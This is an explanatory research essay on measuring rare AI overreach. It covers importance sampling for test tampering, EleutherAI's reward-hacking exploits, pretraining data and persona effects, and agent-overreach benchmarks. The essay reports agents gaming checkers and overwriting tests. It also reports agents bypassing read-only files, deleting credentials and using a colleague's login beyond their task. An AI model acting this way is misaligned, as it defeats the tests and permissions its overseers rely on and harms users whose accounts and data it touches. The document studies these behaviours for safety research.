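Suppose the reference tampers with `split_bill` in 0.1% of runs, usually by loosening the test and occasionally by skipping it. An evaluator could use either of two proposals:

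| | Loosens the test | Skips the test | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.09% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| Good proposal | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Poor proposal | 0.01% | 49.99% | 50% |

With the good proposal, each tampered run has a weight of 0.002. A hundred runs include about 50 tampered ones, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/100, or 0.1%, the correct value. Getting 50 tampered runs by sampling from the reference directly would take about 50,000 runs.

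The poor proposal tampers just as often but nearly always by skipping the test, and each skipped test has a weight of only 0.0002. In 99% of attempts, none of the hundred runs loosens the test, and the estimate is near 0.01%, ten times too low. In the other 1%, one run loosens the test, with a weight of 9, and the estimate rises to about 9%. The average over many attempts is still 0.1%, but an evaluator who makes only one attempt will almost certainly get a much lower estimate and will be unable to detect the error from the sample.

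The method therefore works better when the proposal overreaches in the same ways as the reference. Angell and colleagues create their proposal by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes the model less likely to refuse. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting would, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They did not test reasoning models or agents.

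Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model to produce the rare event, with a KL penalty to stop the copy from settling on a few unnatural ways of doing so. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as counting. The events were simple, such as a particular word appearing in a small model's text, because the researchers needed cases where they could calculate the right answer independently. They also consider an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. They suggest training the copy towards the delete command alone, since every such run must contain one, but they have not tried this on an agent.

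### An experiment with coding exploits

In 2026 the open-model research group EleutherAI tested importance sampling on reward hacking. It built a set of coding problems with 26 types of exploit, which include reading expected answers that the checking program leaves exposed, supplying one's own tests, and triggering faulty error handling. Each problem has a checker vulnerable to one type of exploit and a secure checker that is not. A solution counts as an exploit if it passes the vulnerable checker and fails the secure one.

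The group had first tried to produce exploits by reinforcement learning. The Qwen 3 models it trained learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits, EleutherAI reported in an earlier post. Many of the apparent hacks were honest but buggy programs that had passed weak tests. So the group switched to supervised fine-tuning, which was cheaper and more predictable, and to GPT-OSS-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It fine-tuned this model on examples of 14 exploit types, saved copies along the way, and tested them on 10 other types. (It had dropped two types because their problems were poor.)

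For the proposal, EleutherAI fine-tuned another copy of GPT-OSS-20b on exploits of the test types, leaving the reasoning out of the examples. When this copy then solved problems with reasoning, it often wrote about exploiting the checker. EleutherAI placed the opening words of that reasoning at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the tested model continue. The weight p/q compares how probable those opening words are under the two models. Because the fine-tuning had not trained the copy's reasoning directly, EleutherAI expected the openings to be fairly natural for the tested model, and they were more natural than openings written by Claude or taken from a fine-tuned Qwen model.

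EleutherAI also measured the true rate by running the tested model without any added words, 64 times per problem at the early checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

At the first checkpoint, after almost no fine-tuning, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. A developer who believed it would expect no exploits in a million training runs, but at the measured rate there would be about 290. The measured rate is rough because it is based on about two exploits in some 10,000 attempts. The true rate could easily be ten times lower, but that would explain very little of the gap. The estimates became reasonably accurate only when exploits were common enough to count, and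 even then one of them exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability.

The *trend* in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI used the slope of the estimate over the first few checkpoints as a score to predict which types of exploit would later appear in more than 10% of attempts. It judged the predictions by AUC, the chance that a type that emerged had a higher score than one that didn't. A perfect AUC is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Importance sampling had an AUC of 0.90 at an early cutoff and 1.00 at a slightly later one. A shortcut, which used the log-probabilities of written example exploits placed straight after the problem with no reasoning, had AUCs of 0.50 and 0.45, no better than guessing.

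EleutherAI warns that the prediction task was too easy. It had only 16 cases. Exploits failed to emerge in ten of them, and eight of those ten came from control models trained on unrelated data. The method mostly had to distinguish a model that was learning to exploit from models that were not. In a real reinforcement learning run, both outcomes would come from the same training, and the model might find exploits that nobody was monitoring. The result is a good reason to try the method on such a run, but developers can't yet use it as a warning system.

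### Most early exploits looked accidental

EleutherAI based its proposal on the assumption that a model reasons about how to exploit a checker before doing so. To find out why the estimates were so low, the group searched the reasoning behind real exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word for three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, 62.5% of 56 at checkpoint 15, and 16.7% of 192 at checkpoint 44. Even then, the first such word typically appeared about 40% of the way through the reasoning.

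Early on, the model mostly reasoned in an ordinary way and happened to write code that exploited the checker. The proposal began with talk of exploiting, so it missed this most common route, much as the poor proposal did in the `split_bill` example. A word search is a crude test because a model can describe a trick without calling it one, and four exploits are a very small sample. But the much larger sample at checkpoint 15 supports the same conclusion.

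*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that doesn't require guessing how the model reaches the rare event. The method draws every word from the original model. It starts many answers at once, pauses them at intervals, and groups them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies answers in sparse groups and discards some in crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. For example, if two partial answers out of 100 look promising, the method might replace them with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0004 instead of 0.01. The estimate is right on average however the answers are grouped, though bad grouping makes it less efficient.

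This method might suit agents, since a run that has just opened the test file is an obvious one to copy, although the evaluator would also have to copy the computer's state. It would help less with accidental exploits. If a run that will end in an exploit looks like every other run until the last moment, the evaluator has nothing to group runs by, and the method is hardly better than counting.

Wu and Hilton explore a way to estimate the probability of an output without finding any examples of it. They fit a statistical distribution to a model's internal activations and extrapolate into its tail. Importance sampling was more accurate than this method in their tests, which used very small models and covered only single-word outputs over random prompts. Parulekar and Liu (2026) show in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the best method depends on how heavily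 each kind of error is penalised. A method that tends to overestimate does better when underestimates are penalised heavily. Underestimates are the greater concern for a KL penalty, because a developer who underestimates the rate of tampering will rely on the penalty for restraint it doesn't provide.

### When a low rate reflects a norm

Reinforcement learning rewards an accidental exploit as much as a deliberate one, so both count towards the starting rate. But a low rate of accidental exploits is weak evidence of a norm, because the model may just rarely come across the flaw.

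The rate of a deliberate exploit is the probability that the model notices the opening multiplied by the probability that it then uses it. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could therefore come from a model that notices the opening once in 10,000 runs and always uses it, or from one that always notices it but uses it only once in 10,000 runs. Only the second model has learned restraint, but the KL penalty on that task is the same for both. The first model's low rate is much more fragile, because an error message in another training task could reveal the opening and raise the rate to nearly 1. The penalty would then barely discourage the exploit on that task.

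Some accidental exploits may not be overreach. Each of EleutherAI's problems included a hint about the flaw, meant to look like a specification, a log or an error message. A model that follows such a hint may have interpreted it as part of the user's request, in which case the exploit is little evidence of whether the model respects limits.

EleutherAI's added reasoning comes closer to testing restraint because it gives the model the idea of exploiting. At the first checkpoint, adding five words of reasoning from the fine-tuned copy led to exploits in 4.1% of runs, and adding 100 words led to them in 18.6%, compared with about 0.03% when the model reasoned unaided. The unaided rate was therefore low in large part because the model seldom began reasoning toward an exploit. The runs without a successful exploit are hard to interpret, since the model may have held back or may have tried and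 failed. The added words also often expressed an intention to exploit, which pushes the model toward exploiting as well as informing it. A cleaner test would add reasoning that points out the flaw without proposing to use it, and then count attempted exploits rather than successful ones.

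## What does pretraining teach a model about exceeding its authority?

Pretraining text contains many examples of developers doing more than a task needed, but very few of developers deciding not to. Most of those developers had the authority to do the extra work, but an AI agent working in the same files may not. How much a base model repeats their habits when acting as an agent depends on what kind of person or machine the text seems to describe.

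### What developers leave in the record

Public code repositories store a program's history as *commits*, batches of changes that a developer saves with a short description. A commit described as a bug fix often contains other changes. For *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) had four researchers label each changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. A label counted if three agreed. Only 25.1% of the changed lines fixed the bug. Much of the rest was good practice, since 39.6% of the lines changed tests and 14.0% changed documentation. But 7.8% of the commits also reorganised working code, and 2.9% contained an improvement unrelated to the bug.

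The true figures may be higher, because the labellers often disagreed. For 14.3% of the changed lines in production code, no label got three votes, mostly because the labellers disagreed about whether the change was part of the fix. Depending on how one counts those lines, between 12% and 35% of the bugs had a fix mixed with code changes it didn't need. Unrelated changes are somewhat less common in edits to answers on the programming site Stack Overflow. *On Using Stack Overflow Comment-Edit Pairs to recommend code maintenance changes* (2020) found them in 11% of 1,482 edits that responded to a comment. A model that learned the limits of a task from such examples would learn limits that experienced readers can't identify exactly.

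Developers also switch off tests. *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examines five years of history in 15 large Java systems. Among about 122,000 commits, 949 disabled tests, or about 1 in 130, and they contained 3,111 such changes. In 40% of the cases sampled to find out why, the developers were hiding a test failure. Usually they were still working on the bug, sometimes the test failed at random, and in seven cases they had given up on a difficult problem. Developers re-enabled only 31% of the tests in this group after a fix. Of all the disabled tests, 41% were still off when the study period ended.

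An agent that disabled the failing `split_bill` test to get a pass would be tampering, but disabling a test was often legitimate for these developers. Chromium's *On disabling tests*, guidance for developers of Google's open-source browser, calls for disabling a test in certain situations, such as when another change has temporarily broken it. Kim and colleagues counted only changes that had reached a project's main branch, so presumably someone with authority over the project had accepted them. The changed file rarely records the reason or the approval, so it usually shows a model only that someone disabled a test, not who was entitled to decide.

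A reference policy that disabled tests as often as these developers did, in about 0.8% of attempts, would exceed the limit of 1 in 250 (0.4%) calculated earlier for a task that the reference solves honestly 40% of the time. The comparison is loose because the 0.8% includes authorised cases, which would make it too high, but also averages over many commits in which no test was failing, so the rate on a hard bug could be much higher.

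Developers also often grant software more access than it needs. Many projects on the code-hosting site GitHub use automated jobs to build and test their software, and each job receives a token that determines what it may change. Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025), in *Granite*, examined 12,915 jobs from popular projects and found that 46.3% had more permissions than they needed. They also cite an earlier study in which 99.8% of workflows (the files that define the jobs) could write to the repository as well as read it. Most of this seems to happen because developers leave the default settings unchanged. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows don't specify which permissions they need, in which case GitHub's default can give them write access to everything. More serious risks, such as unsafe handling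 of secrets, were much rarer, at 4.7%.

Granting a job too much access is different from using access one shouldn't have. These files would teach a model to write overly broad permission settings, but they contain little evidence about whether to use an administrator's password found in a deployment script.

### Restraint leaves few traces

If a developer considers loosening the `split_bill` test, decides that this would be wrong, and fixes the rounding instead, the commit looks exactly like one from a developer who never considered it. A developer who finds the administrator's password and leaves it alone changes no file. Kim and colleagues could count disabled tests because the commit history recorded each one, but it doesn't record how many failing tests people were tempted to disable and didn't. The studies therefore lack the denominator that matters most here, the number of times tampering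 would have been useful.

Commits also omit some misbehaviour. A developer might loosen a test while debugging and restore it before committing, and the commit would show neither step. An agent's trajectory includes every such step, so commits are an incomplete guide to what a model should predict halfway through a run.

Restraint is more visible where people write about it, in code reviews, style guides and accounts of failures. Much of this writing states rules that people may not follow in practice. GitHub advises developers to grant only the permissions a job needs, but Moazen and colleagues observe that developers often don't. A base model can learn the rule from the documentation and the habit from workflow files. When it writes a workflow file, the existing files resemble that task more closely than the documentation does.

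### The character behind the action

A base model has no single rate of tampering, because its predictions depend on who seems to be acting in the document. In principle, the probability of an act is a sum over all the characters who fit the text so far:

P(act | text) = Σ P(character | text) × P(act | character, text).

Suppose the log of a `split_bill` session has a 95% chance of describing a careful engineer, who loosens a failing test once in 10,000 sessions, and a 5% chance of describing a careless one, who does it once in ten sessions. The model should predict loosening about 0.5% of the time. Nearly all of this comes from the careless engineer, so making the careful one more scrupulous would barely lower it. Once a loosened test appears in the log, the probability that the log describes the careless engineer rises to 98%. If both engineers' rates stay the same, the predicted rate for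 the next test is almost 10%.

The mixture also lowers the KL penalty for tampering. A policy that always loosened the test would diverge by 9.2 nats from a reference that modeled only the careful engineer, but by 5.3 nats from one that also included the careless engineer. Training text could reduce the risk by showing engineers who behave better, or by making it clearer that the agent is one of the careful ones.

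### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues build this idea into a general account of AI assistants, the *persona selection model*. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training refines one of these, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. They acknowledge that the idea isn't new, but they bring together the evidence for it.

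In one set of experiments, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and the model began to express a wish to harm people. On the persona account, the training made it more likely that the Assistant was the sort of character who sabotages a user's code, and such characters tend to be malicious in other ways. This broader change did not occur when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same, but on this account writing it was now a sign of following instructions. If this explanation is right, a model can learn different things from the same action depending on whether the text shows that somebody authorised it, information that commit histories usually omit.

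Training of this kind also strengthened a feature in GPT-4o's internal activity that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Directly strengthening the feature made the model misbehave more often, and suppressing it made the model misbehave less often. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a common goal of rogue AIs in fiction. They find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this answer.

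Some behaviour fits the account less easily. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no and then corrected itself, which people seldom do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a coherent character and failed. They may be right, but the account is difficult to refute if it attributes human-like behaviour to the character and everything else to a poor portrayal. They also note that the internal evidence may be biased, because researchers may find features from pretraining easier to interpret than features created by post-training.

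They leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behaviour. On the *operating system* view, the underlying model only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it. On the *shoggoth* view, the model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a mask. On the *router* view, which lies between these two, a simple mechanism learns which character to bring out. For example, a developer might train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray a liar, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. An agent might similarly come to tamper with tests by switching to a character who sincerely believes that editing them is part of the job.

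In one experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 liked, and helping to poison a city's water supply, which it strongly disliked. When the model continued the user's message, the coin landed on the dice problem 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1%. Across many versions of the test, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore affected text outside the Assistant's lines, though Marks and colleagues think several of the competing views could explain this.

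The dispute matters more for what reinforcement learning does after pretraining than for the pretrained reference policy itself, since most researchers think base models have no goals of their own. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman chess and Go programs with no human examples to imitate, so it can evidently create goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any character. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training would give it more opportunity to do so in language models.

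### Base models that refuse

If norms come with characters, some of them should be visible before post-training. Researchers have looked for this mainly in refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states that base models do not refuse harmful requests, although it found that they already contain the internal pattern, or *refusal direction*, that chat models use for refusing. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a research post from the same year, contradicts the first claim. It tested three base models on 100 harmful requests, and they refused 48% on average. The corresponding chat models refused 90%. According to the post's summary, both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing indiscriminately.

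Adding the refusal direction to the base models' internal activity raised their refusals of harmful requests above 88%. Removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals in two of the models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, so chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism those two already had. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also acknowledges that base models refuse some harmful instructions.

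These models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals, which people copied onto the web after its release in November 2022. But the third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web pages collected before that date, and it still refused about half of the requests. Unlike the other models' refusals, its refusals were short and blunt, and some included a statement that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help. Removing the refusal direction did not stop them.

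Readers of the post offered other explanations. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Qwen's developers had added synthetic text and examples of instructions to the data for Qwen 2, and might have done the same for Qwen 1.5. Such models are "base" models only in a weak sense. One contributor tried the requests on Pythia 12B, whose training data is public, and it refused just 13% of them. One co-author of the post eventually favoured a more mundane explanation, that people online very often say they can't help because they don't know how. The LLaMA 1 result shows that text from ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation, though such text may still explain why the newer models' refusals sound so much like a chatbot's.

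The discussion also included an example of how much the character matters. When the contributor opened the conversation with a sentence describing a helpful, polite AI assistant, Pythia's refusal rate rose from 13% to 100%, although many of these refusals were also of the incompetent kind. Another reader remarked that a base model would probably predict far fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

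Developers can change this behaviour through pretraining text alone. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a model pretrained with added reflections on safety. Before any fine-tuning, attacks designed to produce harmful text succeeded against it 2.92% of the time, compared with 9.89% for the baseline model.

None of this evidence measures restraint during an innocent task. The refusal tests use visibly harmful requests, whereas an agent asked to fix `split_bill` has a harmless request and must notice that one way of carrying it out is off limits. The refusal post also recorded only each model's most predictable answer. Angell and colleagues found that this can hide harmful answers that appear in repeated sampling.

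### Changing what the corpus says about AI

An agent's log may describe an AI system instead of a human engineer, so text about AI could matter more than commit histories. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, that differed mainly in the text about AI they learned from. For one model, they removed most such text, replacing about 9% of the data. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training tokens, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

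They then asked each base model 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action would serve many different goals, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered situations like the ones they described. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and no synthetic documents matched them.

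| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The questions presented the options in both orders, so a model that guessed would score 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% might mean it expected AI systems to misbehave nearly half the time, or that it often had no clear expectation. The rise to 51% is hard to interpret for the same reason, and it did not extend to the held-out questions. But guessing can't explain the falls to 22% and 6%. Removing the text about AI made the models choose better, which supports the worry that ordinary web text gives AI characters a bad example.

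Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues note that their aligned documents often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and decides against it. These documents supply examples of restraint that ordinary text lacks. The filtered model's training data contained few examples of AI systems in high-stakes situations, good or bad, so the model had to generalize from the rest of its training.

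The influence of pretraining survived substantial later training. All four models went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and then preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one with added aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

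Two results after post-training were unexpected. The model pretrained on aligned examples became slightly more misaligned than it had been as a base model. Tice and colleagues attribute this to safety data that covered misuse by people but hardly any deception or power-seeking by AI. The model pretrained on misaligned examples ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one, perhaps because a model that has learned to represent bad behaviour clearly is easier to train away from it. So pretraining on bad examples does not necessarily make the final model worse, at least with this kind of post-training.

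The timing of the aligned documents made only a small difference. Models that received them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for models that received them only in the last 1% of base-model training. The added documents lowered average scores on ordinary capability tests by two to four percentage points.

A two-option question can't show what a model would do with tools. It spells out the misaligned action, so the model doesn't have to discover it, and it leaves out other possibilities such as asking the user. An agent may also face the decision just after seeing three legitimate fixes fail, which the question doesn't reproduce. The model answering the question makes only one choice, whereas an agent makes many, and each affects what it is likely to do next. Some overreach wouldn't resemble these questions. For example,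 an agent might delete `.env.old` because it looks like clutter, without weighing obedience against power. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for tests with tools. They also did not use reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

Even a 6% probability of tampering would also be far too high for a KL penalty to discourage it, and there is no reason to expect that figure to carry over to tampering from a different kind of decision. The evidence is much stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Text about how AI systems behave changes how a base model predicts an AI assistant will behave.

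### Documents about reward hacking

An earlier experiment at Anthropic comes closer to test tampering. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright et al., 2025) used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on generated texts that resemble pretraining documents. One set of texts described Claude as never hacking its reward, and the other described it as always doing so when it gets the chance. The texts discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it.

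Hu and colleagues trained several pretrained models on either documents in which Claude reward hacks or documents in which it doesn't. They then gave the models tasks that could elicit reward hacking, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone with reported faults. In one of their most capable models, the rate of hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set of documents and fell to 3.5% after the second. In a version of Claude Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. However, one model did not hack more after the first set, and the smallest did not hack less after the second. A classifier judged which answers counted as hacking, and some of its criteria, such as pretentious language, could also catch innocent answers.

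The test-tampering result is less ambiguous. Hu and colleagues gave the Haiku models simple Python problems and the code that would grade their answers. A flaw in that code allowed a submission to replace the test function with one that always passed, and comments in the code pointed out the flaw. The models had received only light reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct formatting. The model without synthetic documents tried to overwrite the test in 0.02% of cases. The rate was 0.09% after training on documents in which Claude hacks, and 0.01% after training on documents in which it doesn't. Only the model trained on documents in which Claude hacks ever succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

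This is fairly close to a measurement of how often a base model tampers, and the rate is low, at 1 in 5,000. That is well within the limit of 1 in 250 for a task that the reference often solves honestly, but it exceeds the limit of about 1 in 9,900 for a task that the reference solves honestly 1% of the time. These problems were easy, so the models rarely needed to cheat, and a small model may also have failed to see how to use the flaw. How often the same model would tamper when given a bug it couldn't fix is unknown.

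Later training removed the most serious effects. After more realistic SFT or reinforcement learning for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero or to a rate Hu and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero. Some milder effects remained. Models trained on the documents in which Claude hacks still hacked slightly more after every form of later training, although some of these differences may be noise. Models trained on the opposite documents still hacked less after reinforcement learning, but not after SFT. Hu and colleagues tested SFT and reinforcement learning separately, and expect that applying them in sequence, as developers normally do, would remove more of the effect.

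They also found an effect of earlier training that the usual tests would have missed. They took models that showed very little reasoning about reward after SFT and trained them by reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded hacks as well as honest solutions. All the models began to hack more, but those that had earlier trained on documents in which Claude hacks reasoned about maximising reward much more often than the rest. SFT had hidden this effect, which appeared once training rewarded hacking. This is at least compatible with Anthropic's later diagnosis that Claude 4 models fell back on their pretraining prior where safety training had left gaps.

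The number of documents may affect how long their influence lasts. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

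The effect that Tice and colleagues found survived training on millions of conversations, but even their late-stage version used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, roughly a hundred times as much as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used. The models and tests also differed, so the amount of text is only a plausible explanation. If it is the right one, later training could easily overwrite norms that pretraining text mentions only occasionally, probably including a rule against using a password found in a deployment script.

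## How often do trained agents overreach when nothing forbids it?

Published rates of overreach in trained agents range from 0.2% of test runs to more than 90%, depending on the situation and the software around the model. These agents matter here because a finished model can serve as the starting or reference policy for the next round of reinforcement learning. For example, the specialist models used as references in the last stage of *DeepSeek-V4* had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Developers also use finished agents' trajectories as training data for other models.

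Finished agents are only indirect evidence about a reference policy that has had supervised training alone. Reinforcement learning may have raised their rate of overreach, and safety training may have lowered it. The surrounding software also affects that rate because it supplies the agent's tools and standing instructions and determines whether the agent must stop and ask.

### Ordinary requests with unstated limits

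Qu and colleagues' benchmark is the most direct attempt to measure overreach on harmless tasks. The definition of an overeager action given earlier refers to sensitive places. The researchers listed these places before the runs, and they include SSH keys and command history. Considering a forbidden act without carrying it out doesn't count as overeager. Loosening the `split_bill` test would count, whether or not the tests then passed.

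In the tidying scenario with `.env.old`, only two of the directory's five files were clearly rubbish, but three of the four agent products in the study deleted the credentials. In another scenario, similar to the one with the administrator's password in the deployment script, the user asks the agent to deploy a service to a staging server, and the command history contains an old database password. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, searched the history for the password, wrote it into a configuration file and completed the deployment.

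The full benchmark has 500 scenarios covering 24 types of overreach, and Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 tests with four products and six models. They included a scenario only if the task could be finished without overreaching and a scripted cautious agent set off fewer of its traps than a scripted reckless one. They switched off the prompts that normally ask a user to confirm an action. Fixed rules, not another model, decided whether the agent had overreached in each run. When two people reviewed 50 runs, they agreed that the agent had overreached in 19 of the 25 the rules had flagged, and they found no overreach that the rules had missed. All six false alarms involved one type of scenario, about the timing of file operations.

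### The same model in different software

The rates varied more with the software than with the model.

| Software | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Qu and colleagues' earlier study, ran 10,000 tests on the same four products with five models, and OpenHands went from the lowest overreach rate to the highest. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it overreached in 42.8% of runs, up from 1.1% in the earlier study, although both studies used OpenHands release 0.59. This makes it hard to accept the earlier study's explanation that OpenHands had low rates because it asks before it continues. Across all combinations of product and model, the rate was 19.5%, ranging from 4.8%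 for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. The choice of product accounted for 56% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the choice of AI model for 21%, and particular pairings of the two for the rest.

The change in scoring probably explains much of the reversal. SNARE also flags a run if the agent leaves behind or removes any file without being asked, even if the user would have accepted it. Agents triggered the traps for specific forbidden acts in only about 2% to 6% of runs on average, so the file rule must have produced most of the 19.5%. An agent that leaves scratch files behind would do badly on this measure without doing anything dangerous.

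SNARE was also designed to provoke overreach. It steers later runs toward scenarios like those that have already triggered it, and it adds pressure to the prompts, such as a demo in five minutes. One added phrase invites the agent to "clean up anything else", which a reasonable person could take as permission. The paper describes its figures as elicitation rates and warns that they don't measure how often overreach happens in normal use.

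Both studies still have a practical implication for the KL penalty, which compares the trained model and the reference inside the developer's own training software, with its particular tools and instructions. If the same model can overreach in 1% of runs in one program and 28% in another, a rate from someone else's benchmark is a poor guide to what the reference will do in that software.

### Locked files and a colleague's account

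A capable model may also recognise an artificial scenario as a test and behave better. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, reduced this problem by starting from real work. They cut 100 recorded coding sessions partway through and had the agent under test continue each one with its own replies and commands, while a second model wrote the user's messages and the computer's output. A judge found the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals, and the agent voiced suspicion that the situation was artificial in only five of 900 runs.

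Lim and Neo put three recent models, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, into three situations:

- The agent has to edit a file to build a feature, and the computer reports that the file is read-only. The models got around the protection, or tried to, in 87% to 94% of runs.
- The user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow. The models changed files anyway in 6% to 31% of runs, with Kimi K3 at the top.
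- The agent's own login fails while it is submitting code, and a colleague's working login is nearby. The models used it in 1% to 6% of runs.

In one of the runs with a colleague's login, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that "switching accounts might be risky" and then switched. When the simulated user objected that the submission now appeared under the colleague's name, the agent logged in as her again to withdraw it.

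The 1% to 6% rate probably understates how often the models would use a colleague's credentials if they found them. In some runs the agent never executed a command that would have revealed the credentials, so it could not have used them.

Most of this behaviour was mild. The models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10 that combined how far the agent went beyond its task with how much harm it did. A person checked ten of the question-only runs and disagreed with the automated judge on three, all involving unrequested edits to comments or documentation that would alarm few users.

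### Shortcuts in Qwen's training runs

The studies above used test scenarios. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, counts shortcuts in a model's attempts at real training tasks, which is closer to what reinforcement learning would reward. The model, an internal version of Qwen-Turbo, solved 60% of the tasks. The last column of the table, calculated from the team's figures, shows the share of passing runs that contained each behaviour.

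| Behaviour | Share of all runs | Pass rate of these runs | Share of passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.6% | 19.9% |
| Tailoring the patch to the grader | 8.78% | 56.4% | 8.3% |
| Changing the test set-up | 8.25% | 41.5% | 5.7% |
| Looking up the fix online | 7.03% | 61.7% | 7.2% |
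| Retrieving the actual solution | 4.32% | 72.3% | 5.2% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.3% | 2.9% |

The last column matters because, with a small β, the best policy under a KL penalty overreaches about as often as the reference's passing runs do. If Qwen-Turbo were the reference and all these tasks were alike, about 3% of successful runs would still change tests or expected results under the penalty, well above the 1% ceiling used in the earlier calculations.

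Runs that changed tests passed less often than average, but this doesn't show that training would discourage tampering. If the model tampers mainly on tasks it would otherwise fail, tampering can raise its chance of passing those tasks even though runs with tampering pass less often than average. Reinforcement learning of the kind described earlier compares attempts at the same task, so only a comparison within each task would show whether training would encourage or discourage tampering. Retrieving the solution was the only shortcut clearly associated with success, even after the team had removed later changes from the project histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it.

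The categories, which an automated review of the trajectories assigned, are also broad enough to include behavior that isn't cheating. The team's example of changing the tests is the agent mentioned earlier that wrote a new file into the test directory, apparently just to reproduce a bug. Its example of changing the test set-up is an agent planning to skip some tests on versions of a library where a feature doesn't work, which can be legitimate. Engineers search a project's history every day, and doing so is a shortcut only when the history contains the answer. The true rate of cheating is therefore probably lower than these figures, though the team gives no way to tell by how much.

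The team also doesn't state what training this version of Qwen-Turbo had received. It may already have been through reinforcement learning, so we can't treat its 3.69% as the rate for a supervised model.

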